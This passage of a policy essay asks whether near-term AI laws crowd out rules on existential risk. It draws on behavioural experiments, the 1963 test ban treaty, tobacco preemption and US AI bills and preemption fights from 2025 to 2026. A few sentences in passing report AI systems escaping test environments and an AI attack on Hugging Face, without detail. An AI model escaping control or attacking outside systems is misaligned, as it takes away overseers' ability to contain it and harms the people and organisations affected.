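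The result may not hold in both directions. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, and a weaker worry may be easier to displace than a firmly held one. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false, but a test in one direction can't support that broad a conclusion.

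The experiments also study individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although a voter can worry about chatbots without worrying less about extinction, a legislative committee that spends its spring on chatbots has less time for anything else.

### When people feel that enough has been done

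David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the other effect in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). A nudge is a policy that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. Their nudge would have enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The larger measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions.

Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first experiment, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though people in it could choose both. In later experiments, some participants decided on the tax before they heard about the nudge, and others decided on the nudge first.

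| Participants | Larger measure | Nudge | Support for the larger measure without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online, half of whom read more about the tax's costs | Carbon tax, costs played down | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| | Carbon tax, costs emphasised | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
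| 802 people online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| | Carbon tax | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 people online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 61% | 43% |
| | Higher social security tax | Retirement saving | 59% | 41% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| | Higher social security tax | Retirement saving | 64% | 54% |

The two differences in the experiment with 800 people could be due to chance, as could the one for social security among the policy graduates. The overall pattern is still fairly clear, and it also appeared among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy.

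The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax. Support fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax, so people were not acting on a general sense that they had done their share. If AI works similarly, a child-safety law should do little to reduce demand for rules against existential risk, while a light law on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, could reduce it noticeably. Under the model of the deciding legislator, the same laws are the concern, but for different reasons.

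This assumes that voters see AI as posing more than one problem. Hoes and Gilardi have some evidence that they do, because participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters. But it is easier to tell these risks apart in a questionnaire than to remember, two years after a law passed, which of them it covered.

Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would have cut emissions much more. In a final experiment, support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Support for the nudge hardly changed, going from 82% to 79%.

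Advocates who back a weak AI law may be able to avoid much of the harm to public demand for stronger rules by being frank about how weak the law is. Raimi (2021) gives climate campaigners similar advice in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, and also suggests presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Politicians have less reason to be frank, since few want to say that their own law will achieve very little.

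### Household energy saving and later studies

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel used it to study whether people who had saved electricity themselves wanted the government to do less. He asked about 12,000 people in Japan whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them first checked off the energy-saving actions they had taken, and this group was about 13% less likely than the other half to support the tax (Kubota, 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*).

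Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that support was slightly lower among people given a checklist with a single easy action, but the difference could have been due to chance. Feeling virtuous did not clearly explain people's opposition to the tax. Werfel concluded that they opposed it because they thought they had already made enough progress.

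Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect or have found it only under certain conditions. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, gave a similar checklist to people in the eastern and midwestern United States, with about 3,200 participants in the first of two studies. The checklist reduced support for a carbon tax only when the description emphasised what individuals would pay, around $60 a month, and participants had not connected their actions with their values. Support rose when participants wrote a sentence or two about how saving energy reflected who they were.

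Three American surveys in 2021 and 2022, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises in *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, found that reminding people of what they had already done about climate change made them more likely to think they had done enough. The reminder did not make them less willing to take part in collective action, and it raised support for a carbon tax on companies. However, a New Zealand survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, reported in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, found that information about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy. The information was less likely to reduce support for biodiversity policy.

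Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, pooled many studies and found that encouraging one green behaviour had almost no average effect on support for green policies (−0.01 standard deviations). Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, pooled 38 studies and found strong evidence that such encouragement did not change people's other behaviour, though they did not look at policy support. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, had some of 125 volunteers take up a new green habit for three weeks. The habit had little direct effect on the policies they supported, but made them more likely to contact their senator about climate change.

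The meta-analyses do not refute Hagmann and colleagues' result. An average effect near zero could mean that small measures have no effect, or that they reduce support for larger ones in some settings and raise it in others. Sparkman and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of this variation is real. Most of this research is also about private habits, whereas Hagmann and colleagues asked about two government policies, which is much closer to the choice between a weak AI law and a strong one.

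It matters who pays, and this is somewhat reassuring for advocates of x-risk rules. A limit on training falls first on a few very large companies, and people who think they have done enough themselves may be happy for companies to do more. Opponents would presumably describe the same limit as a loss to everyone hoping for cheaper medicine or higher wages. If voters accepted that description, they could more easily use an existing AI law as an excuse to reject the limit.

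### Companies that regulate themselves

Companies sometimes adopt modest rules voluntarily, hoping to avoid stricter laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether this works by telling voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect on activists is the most surprising, because they presumably knew best how little such programmes can achieve.

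The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In a 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. A law normally binds the whole industry, so it may reassure people more than a voluntary code that some companies ignore.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports the opposite result from two studies, in which news that companies had changed their practices could increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. The findings are compatible because Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws stricter than companies' existing practices, whereas these studies asked about laws that would require those practices. SB 53 similarly made AI companies' own safety commitments binding. Voluntary action may therefore raise support for a law that copies it and lower support for one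 that goes much further.

### Agreeing to a small request first

Salespeople have long believed that a customer who agrees to something small will then agree to something bigger. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this "foot-in-the-door" effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first been asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even a small request about a different cause, keeping California beautiful, raised agreement to nearly half.

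If politics worked like this, almost any AI law would make the next one easier to pass, even a law about something else. But later experiments produced much weaker results. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled them in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a small, unreliable effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed to a request overall, that would mean roughly 58% agreeing after a smaller request and 42% without one. Hagmann and his colleagues found an average effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

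*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the effect to several processes, including people's desire to be consistent and their tendency to infer their attitudes from what they have done. These processes should affect legislators more than voters. A senator who has publicly voted for an AI law may come to think of AI safety as a personal cause, but most voters have not agreed to anything and may not know the law exists.

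The second meta-analysis also covers the reverse tactic, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for less. It works about as well, but only if the smaller request follows quickly. Advocates who demand a ban on superhuman AI could use it to win a weaker law, though that is the kind of law Samin worries about.

### From survey answers to laws

These experiments measure what people say within minutes of reading about a policy. Hagmann and his colleagues acknowledge that the participants' decisions were hypothetical and that the legislative process might limit the effect. A real AI law would be in force for years before anyone voted on the next one. Voters might forget it by then, or a scandal might convince them that it had failed and that a stricter one was needed.

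A fall in support also matters only in some circumstances. An x-risk rule still has a majority if its support drops from 70% to 60%, but not if it drops from 55% to 45%. Legislators also care how strongly people feel, so a rule with 70% support can fail if hardly anyone would change their vote over it. Experiments on campaign messages, such as those in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), measure what gets people involved, but not what they want after a law has passed.

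Survey participants also can't trade votes, control a committee's agenda or hire lobbyists. A near-term rule could block an existential-risk rule without changing public opinion, because it satisfied the one legislator whose vote mattered. It could also reduce public demand without delaying anything, if officials kept working on stricter rules.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The closest historical parallel to Samin's story may be the treaty that ended most open-air nuclear testing. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public. Governments largely got rid of the fallout, but they kept testing underground and the arms race continued.

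The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954 an American bomb in the Pacific exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. Scientists also worried about radioactive strontium in food. Protests spread around the world, and Adlai Stevenson, who twice ran for president as a Democrat, called for a test ban.

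Many supporters wanted to end all tests, which would have made it harder to develop new weapons and harder for other countries to acquire them. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the treaty. It describes them all as atmospheric, but the totals appear to include some underground tests. After the treaty, the United States carried out about 700 tests by 1992, and the Soviet Union about 500 by 1990. The American average rose from about 18 tests a year to 24, and the Soviet average from 16 to 18, although a pause of nearly three years lowered the earlier averages. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both countries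 develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

The treaty was not a failure by its own standard, because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

Some evidence suggests that the public lost interest in nuclear war after the 1963 test ban treaty. The historian Paul Boyer reports in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The whole drop can't be attributed to the treaty, because the two polls are five years apart and Boyer gives several other reasons for the long lull in activism that followed, including the Vietnam War, which gave activists a different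 cause.

Officials helped keep the subject quiet. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and dust across borders, and the National Security Archive describes a tacit agreement between the superpowers not to publicise these leaks, partly to avoid criticism of all testing. After 1967, newspapers stopped covering American complaints about Soviet leaks. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air and exposed 86 workers. The accident made the front pages and stopped American underground testing for six months, but the government responded by containing its explosions better rather than banning them.

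Still, the governments had spent years failing to agree on a full ban before they signed a partial one. They began negotiating in October 1958 and argued mostly about verification. Scientists using distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In the early 1960s American officials usually talked of 20 visits a year. The Kennedy administration treated 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered 2 or 3. He disliked inspections altogether, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

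Part of the dispute arose because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which made inspections seem more necessary than they were. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for years. The Soviet government also rejected the partial ban for years because it wanted a full one, and Khrushchev gave way only in the late spring of 1963. Holding out for a full ban had allowed more than 200 additional tests in 1961 and 1962 without achieving that ban.

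The partial treaty therefore can't explain why a full ban failed before 1963. It may help explain why the next serious attempt came only under President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977. But the Pentagon opposed a full ban throughout that period and the Cold War continued, which may also explain the delay. Governments agreed on a full ban in 1996, after the Cold War ended, but it is still not in force because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

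The 1963 treaty did what Raimi later advised, since its preamble describes ending all tests for all time as the goal. Public pressure still faded. Fallout was the only part of the arms race that reached people's milk and teeth, and once most of it was gone, people lost their most immediate reason to object. AI may differ because it causes many kinds of visible harm. If a law stopped chatbots from endangering children, people would still be angry about lost jobs, and that anger might keep AI on the political agenda.

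The treaty also required concessions to the military that had little to do with public opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could have defeated it by testifying against it in the Senate. They supported it on condition that the government met their demands for further nuclear testing and improved its ability to monitor other countries. Better monitoring later made a full ban easier to verify, but the promise on testing committed the government to continuing the tests that a full ban would have stopped.

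## Child safety, state laws and federal preemption in the United States

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, issued a rule requiring every cigarette packet and advertisement to warn of death from cancer and other diseases. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" but required no warning in advertisements. The act also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets or, until July 1969, any health statement in advertisements.

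The test ban treaty may have reduced interest in a full ban, but governments could still agree to one. The cigarette law, by contrast, preempted state requirements for stronger warnings.

As July 1969 approached, the Federal Trade Commission again proposed requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette commercials. Congress then passed a law that strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. But the law also stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising for health reasons, this time with no expiry date. States regained only part of that power in 2009.

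States could still tax cigarettes and ban smoking indoors, and both measures worked well. The preemption did less damage than it might have because warnings were only one of several ways to reduce smoking.

If states pass hundreds of laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software, AI companies have a reason to ask Congress for a single national rule, which might also override state laws on catastrophic risk. Bills on nearer harms could also delay bills on existential risk by using up the limited time Congress has for AI.

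### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. Federal medical privacy rules are a floor, because stricter state laws stay in force, whereas the cigarette law was a ceiling. Even SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, works as a ceiling within the state, because it stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on the subject.

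SB 53 requires AI companies to report catastrophic harm, and any loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and far less than catastrophic damage, so the law did not cover it. If Congress copied these reporting rules into federal law as a floor, New York could still require companies to report every escape from a test environment, but a federal ceiling would prevent it from doing so.

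A weak federal law that lets states go further can delay stronger rules only by reducing support for them. If the law preempts stricter state rules, it also blocks the states that still want them.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, and wrote that it "could give the public a false sense of security". Samin makes a similar argument, but supported the bill. OpenAI also opposed the bill, and argued that the federal government should set such rules.

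SB 53 became law a year later and had no such limit on releases. Companies send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025). New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* described the two bills as the first state rules meant to stop advanced AI from causing dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damage. New York's bill would also have forbidden releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with requirements close to SB 53's.

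California soon went further. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. The law requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors.

This counts against the idea that modest laws exhaust legislators' interest. In the model of the deciding legislator, SB 53 was the kind of law most likely to delay a stronger one, because it dealt with the same problem, yet the same legislature added outside assessment within a year. The escapes from test environments that summer may have mattered more than SB 53, but SB 53 at least did not stop legislators from responding to them. Neither new law, however, forbids training a dangerous system.

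### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax bill, without offering federal rules in exchange. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the Senate's later version would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars.

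The Senate could include the moratorium in a budget bill only if it concerned the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal money. It would bind only states that accepted the money. His committee's press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, said the moratorium would not affect those states' "tech-neutral laws", including laws on child online safety.

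Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was not convinced. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, Axios (2025) reported on 30 June. But states could keep such laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and a company could have argued in court that almost any child-safety law imposed such a burden.

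Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025), and that Congress should not block state laws before passing its own protections for children. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the compromise did nothing to protect children or consumers. Seventeen Republican governors had already asked the Senate to drop the plan.

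The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium during a 27-hour series of votes, according to Inside Privacy. The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. If every Democrat opposed it, only four Republicans had to join them to remove it, so a few senators worried about children and musicians could decide the outcome.

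This is the clearest case so far of rules on nearer harms helping rules on catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law in the six months after the vote. A moratorium could have blocked them, or at least made California and New York choose between those laws and federal money. The senators and governors who stopped the moratorium were mostly defending laws on nearer harms.

### The executive order of December 2025

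Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. According to Particle.news' *Bid to Bar State AI Laws Dropped From Defense Bill*, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise dropped the idea for lack of consensus. Senate Majority Leader John Thune also doubted it had the votes.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The order instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also directed White House officials to draft a bill that would override state AI laws.

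The order told officials to exempt certain subjects from the proposed override, including child safety, data centres, and how state governments buy and use AI, but catastrophic risk is not among them. The Commerce Department also had to look for laws that make developers disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. SB 53 could be one of these, since it mostly requires disclosure.

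Hochul signed the RAISE Act a little over a week later. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, so the order did not stop states from legislating on catastrophic risk.

### A draft that overrides laws on development

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would not affect laws on how people use or deploy them.

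Under the draft, a state could therefore still stop a chatbot from flirting with children or an employer from rejecting applicants by algorithm, but it could not limit what a company trains. Nearly all the popular near-term laws govern how AI is used, while the greatest danger from a system that escapes control comes during training and internal use. The draft would thus take away the state power that matters most for existential risk.

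The draft would, however, replace the state laws with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights and respond to serious incidents. The frameworks would also have to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Companies could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the safety requirements. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

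The draft copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies in all 50 states would have duties that only three states now impose. But no state could lower the threshold or require more until the three years were over. SB 813, which California passed after the draft appeared, might also be preempted if a court decided that assessing new models counts as regulating their development.

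Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turns "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft does fairly well on that test when compared with the frontier AI law in place in June, but badly when compared with any stricter state law that might follow.

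The harm from a federal ceiling on state AI laws depends on what states would otherwise have done. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some state passes a law strict enough to stop dangerous training. A three-year ceiling would then remove a 27% chance of such a law (1 − 0.9³). If the yearly chance is 1%, it would remove about a 3% chance. The lower figure seems more realistic because no state has come close to passing such a law. Even if one did, a company might respond by training its models elsewhere.

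The ceiling's expiry date also matters because, in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the outcome depends on what happens if legislators reject a bill. While a ceiling lasts, rejecting a stricter federal bill leaves companies with the existing federal rules. Once it expires, companies face whatever California and New York require, so they have a reason to accept a stricter federal law in exchange for a new ceiling. Something similar happened with cigarettes in 1969, when tobacco companies lost their television commercials but got a broader ceiling with no expiry date.

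### Federal power to block a model

By September, senators were discussing a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz, Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text.

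No state has a comparable power to block models. Someone worried about extinction might well prefer this bill to the existing state laws, even with its ceiling. But like every rule on release, it has the weakness that a company could keep training a model and using it in-house. Cruz described the danger as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out an AI that acts against people on its own. A ceiling on all state AI laws would be hard to justify if the federal law dealt only with weapons.

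| Override | State laws on child safety | State laws on catastrophic risk | What companies must do in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Mostly blocked for ten years, apart from general laws that also cover AI | Blocked for ten years | Nothing | The Senate rewrote it |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Spared if they do not burden AI too much | Blocked for five years in participating states | Nothing | The Senate removed the moratorium, 99–1 |
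| Bill proposed in the executive order, December 2025 | Spared | Not spared | Follow a light national standard | The order itself cannot override state law |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Spared where they regulate use | Replaced by federal rules for three years | Publish risk frameworks and handle serious incidents | Published for comment |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unclear | Overridden | Design models to prevent catastrophe, and accept that the government may block a release | Stalled before the midterms |

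Between May 2025 and September 2026, the proposals required more and more of companies in exchange for preemption. State laws may have contributed to this, because the more states regulate AI, the more a company will give up for a single national rule. Advocates of existential risk rules can use that in negotiations. The incidents of summer 2026 also put pressure on companies, but they cannot explain the June draft, which came out before OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

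### Whether near-term laws caused the push for preemption

If state laws on near-term harms are the reason for preemption, people who campaign for them unintentionally put SB 53 at risk. Some of the evidence supports this. The technology leaders who backed the moratorium said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state requirements, and most of those requirements come from laws on near-term harms. The only state law that Trump's order names or describes is Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems. The June draft would also override California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on watermarks, both of which have little to do with catastrophe.

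But companies were asking for federal rules instead of state ones before most of these laws existed. OpenAI made that argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. A company has more to lose from one law that could delay the release of its best model than from a dozen laws on deepfakes, so SB 1047 and its successors would probably have led to some demand for preemption even without the laws on nearer harms.

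Companies that face the same state laws have also behaved differently. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compares what they told the federal government in 2025. Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" but did not explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it. American Edge, a lobbying group funded with tens of millions of dollars from Meta, planned to spend at least a million dollars on advertisements for the moratorium. Its recent advertisements were about American manufacturing and competition with China. The number of state laws can't fully explain the push for preemption if some of the largest affected companies did not ask for it, though trade groups may have asked on their behalf.

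Business groups also ask for national rules on many other subjects. When the Senate Commerce Committee considered child-safety bills in August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026) instead recommended a federal privacy law with "one clear national standard".

The exemptions are the best evidence that near-term laws serve partly as a justification for a federal override. If companies mainly wanted relief from laws on children, musicians and hiring, an override that spared those laws would be of little use to them. Yet the 2025 compromise spared two of these three kinds of law, the executive order spared laws on children, and the June draft spared nearly all laws on use. Companies may have accepted these exemptions only because they could not get more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups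 did oppose the June draft, as did labour and civil society groups.

Near-term laws probably increased the demand for preemption and supplied much of the public argument for it, though some demand would have existed without them. They also created the opposition that defeated the moratorium, so overall they could make preemption either more or less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without near-term laws there is a 40% chance that companies seriously attempt preemption, and that half of such attempts succeed. The chance of preemption is then 20%. Near-term laws might double the chance of an attempt to 80%, but if their supporters help reduce the success rate to a fifth, the chance of preemption falls to 16%.

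If Congress exempts near-term laws, their supporters may stop opposing the override. If the chance of an attempt stays at 80% and half of attempts again succeed, the chance of a ceiling rises to 40%. The greatest danger to state laws on catastrophic risk therefore comes from near-term laws that prompt an override but are exempt from it. This nearly happened in 2025, when Blackburn accepted an exemption for a day before deciding that it was too weak. A better-drafted exemption might have kept her vote.

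Preemption can also pass Congress as part of a child-safety bill. In 2026 Blackburn combined the Kids Online Safety Act with protections for creators and a limited override of state AI laws. Duball (2026) writes in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that she reframed the children's proposal to fit the Trump administration's position on preemption. MeriTalk reported that her draft would have barred companies from designing chatbots that encourage sexual interactions with minors or promote suicide, with penalties of up to $100,000. Few legislators want to vote against such protections, so if the override had covered frontier AI, Congress might have overridden SB 53 to get them.

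### The committee session that Cruz postponed

Near-term bills could also delay x-risk bills without any override, if Congress considers them first. By Duball's count, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year on 21 July 2026. A committee chair decides which bills get a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

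Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a markup on frontier AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This would be a direct example of a near-term rule displacing a rule on catastrophic risk. Part of the report is true, since the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda for 5 August lists five child-safety bills and no frontier AI bill (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). At a rally in May, Cruz told parents that protecting children was the one thing Washington had to do, even if it did nothing more (The Washington Times, 2026).

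It is less certain whether Cruz cancelled a scheduled session. Duball wrote in July that Cruz was reportedly considering a markup of AI bills on the 29th but had not officially scheduled one. On 30 July Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). The newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly said in early August that Cruz had confirmed a delay, but gave a different reason: senators were still negotiating over mandatory safety tests, government oversight and what companies must do to reduce risks.

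Both explanations may be true, since a chair will naturally take up a bill that is ready before one that is unfinished. Later events suggest that the unfinished negotiations mattered more. The committee approved four of the child-safety bills on 5 August, which freed its time. Almost eight weeks later, Cruz still had no frontier AI bill that both parties supported. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said that any markup would have to wait until after the election and added, "I'm frustrated by that." The child-safety session therefore probably delayed the frontier bill little or not at all, unless senators and their staff would have reached agreement sooner without the extra work.

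The remaining disputes were about AI, including who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have to block models. Newsquawk, citing the political newsletter Punchbowl News, later reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. More time would have helped only if those senators were open to persuasion.

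### Other competitors for time

Child safety was one of many subjects on the Senate's list. In the last week before the recess, Franklin Square Tech Weekly also listed government funding, Russia sanctions, cryptocurrency and dozens of nominations. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, thought a college sports bill might delay Cruz's technology session. The objection that child-safety bills take up time therefore applies more strongly to the college sports bill.

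The House did not use all the time it had to pass AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. The House still left early and was not due back until after the midterm elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

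Bills on near-term harms moved faster. The House approved a package of child-safety measures by a large margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In its last week before the recess, it also passed a bill on how data centres affect electricity bills. Legislators find such measures easier to agree on, so they can seem to delay a harder bill even when it would have stalled without them.

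How much of Congress's time child safety takes up depends partly on whether Congress passes a law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, but it did not pass the House. The House's 2026 package left out the duty of care towards children that the Senate wanted to impose on platforms, so the two chambers still disagreed. If the concern is that child safety uses up scarce legislative time, passing a law would help more than blocking one, because members reintroduce popular bills that fail in the next Congress.

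The fight over KOSA may also affect the frontier bill because both bills rely on a duty of care. Senators who have spent years defending that idea for social media will find it familiar when Klobuchar and Cruz apply it to AI developers. House Republicans who rejected it in a children's safety bill may also reject it for AI developers.

Displacement can also happen in the other direction, with a fight over preemption taking time from child safety. After the moratorium failed in July 2025, Axios (2025) suggested that the distraction might make it harder to return to talks on KOSA.

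### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Cruz will lose his committee chair and with it control of the committee's agenda. Democrats may be more willing to choose a floor, since they united against the moratorium in 2025, but Trahan's draft shows that some will accept a temporary ceiling in return for federal duties.

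Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax," then signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of AI companies on the 29th. If he insists on preemption, Democrats will have to decide which state laws to give up.

States have also acted without passing AI laws. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If the case rests on general laws, the June draft might not block it, because the draft overrides only laws that specifically regulate AI development. Courts would have to decide whether an order to stop developing a model amounts to such regulation.

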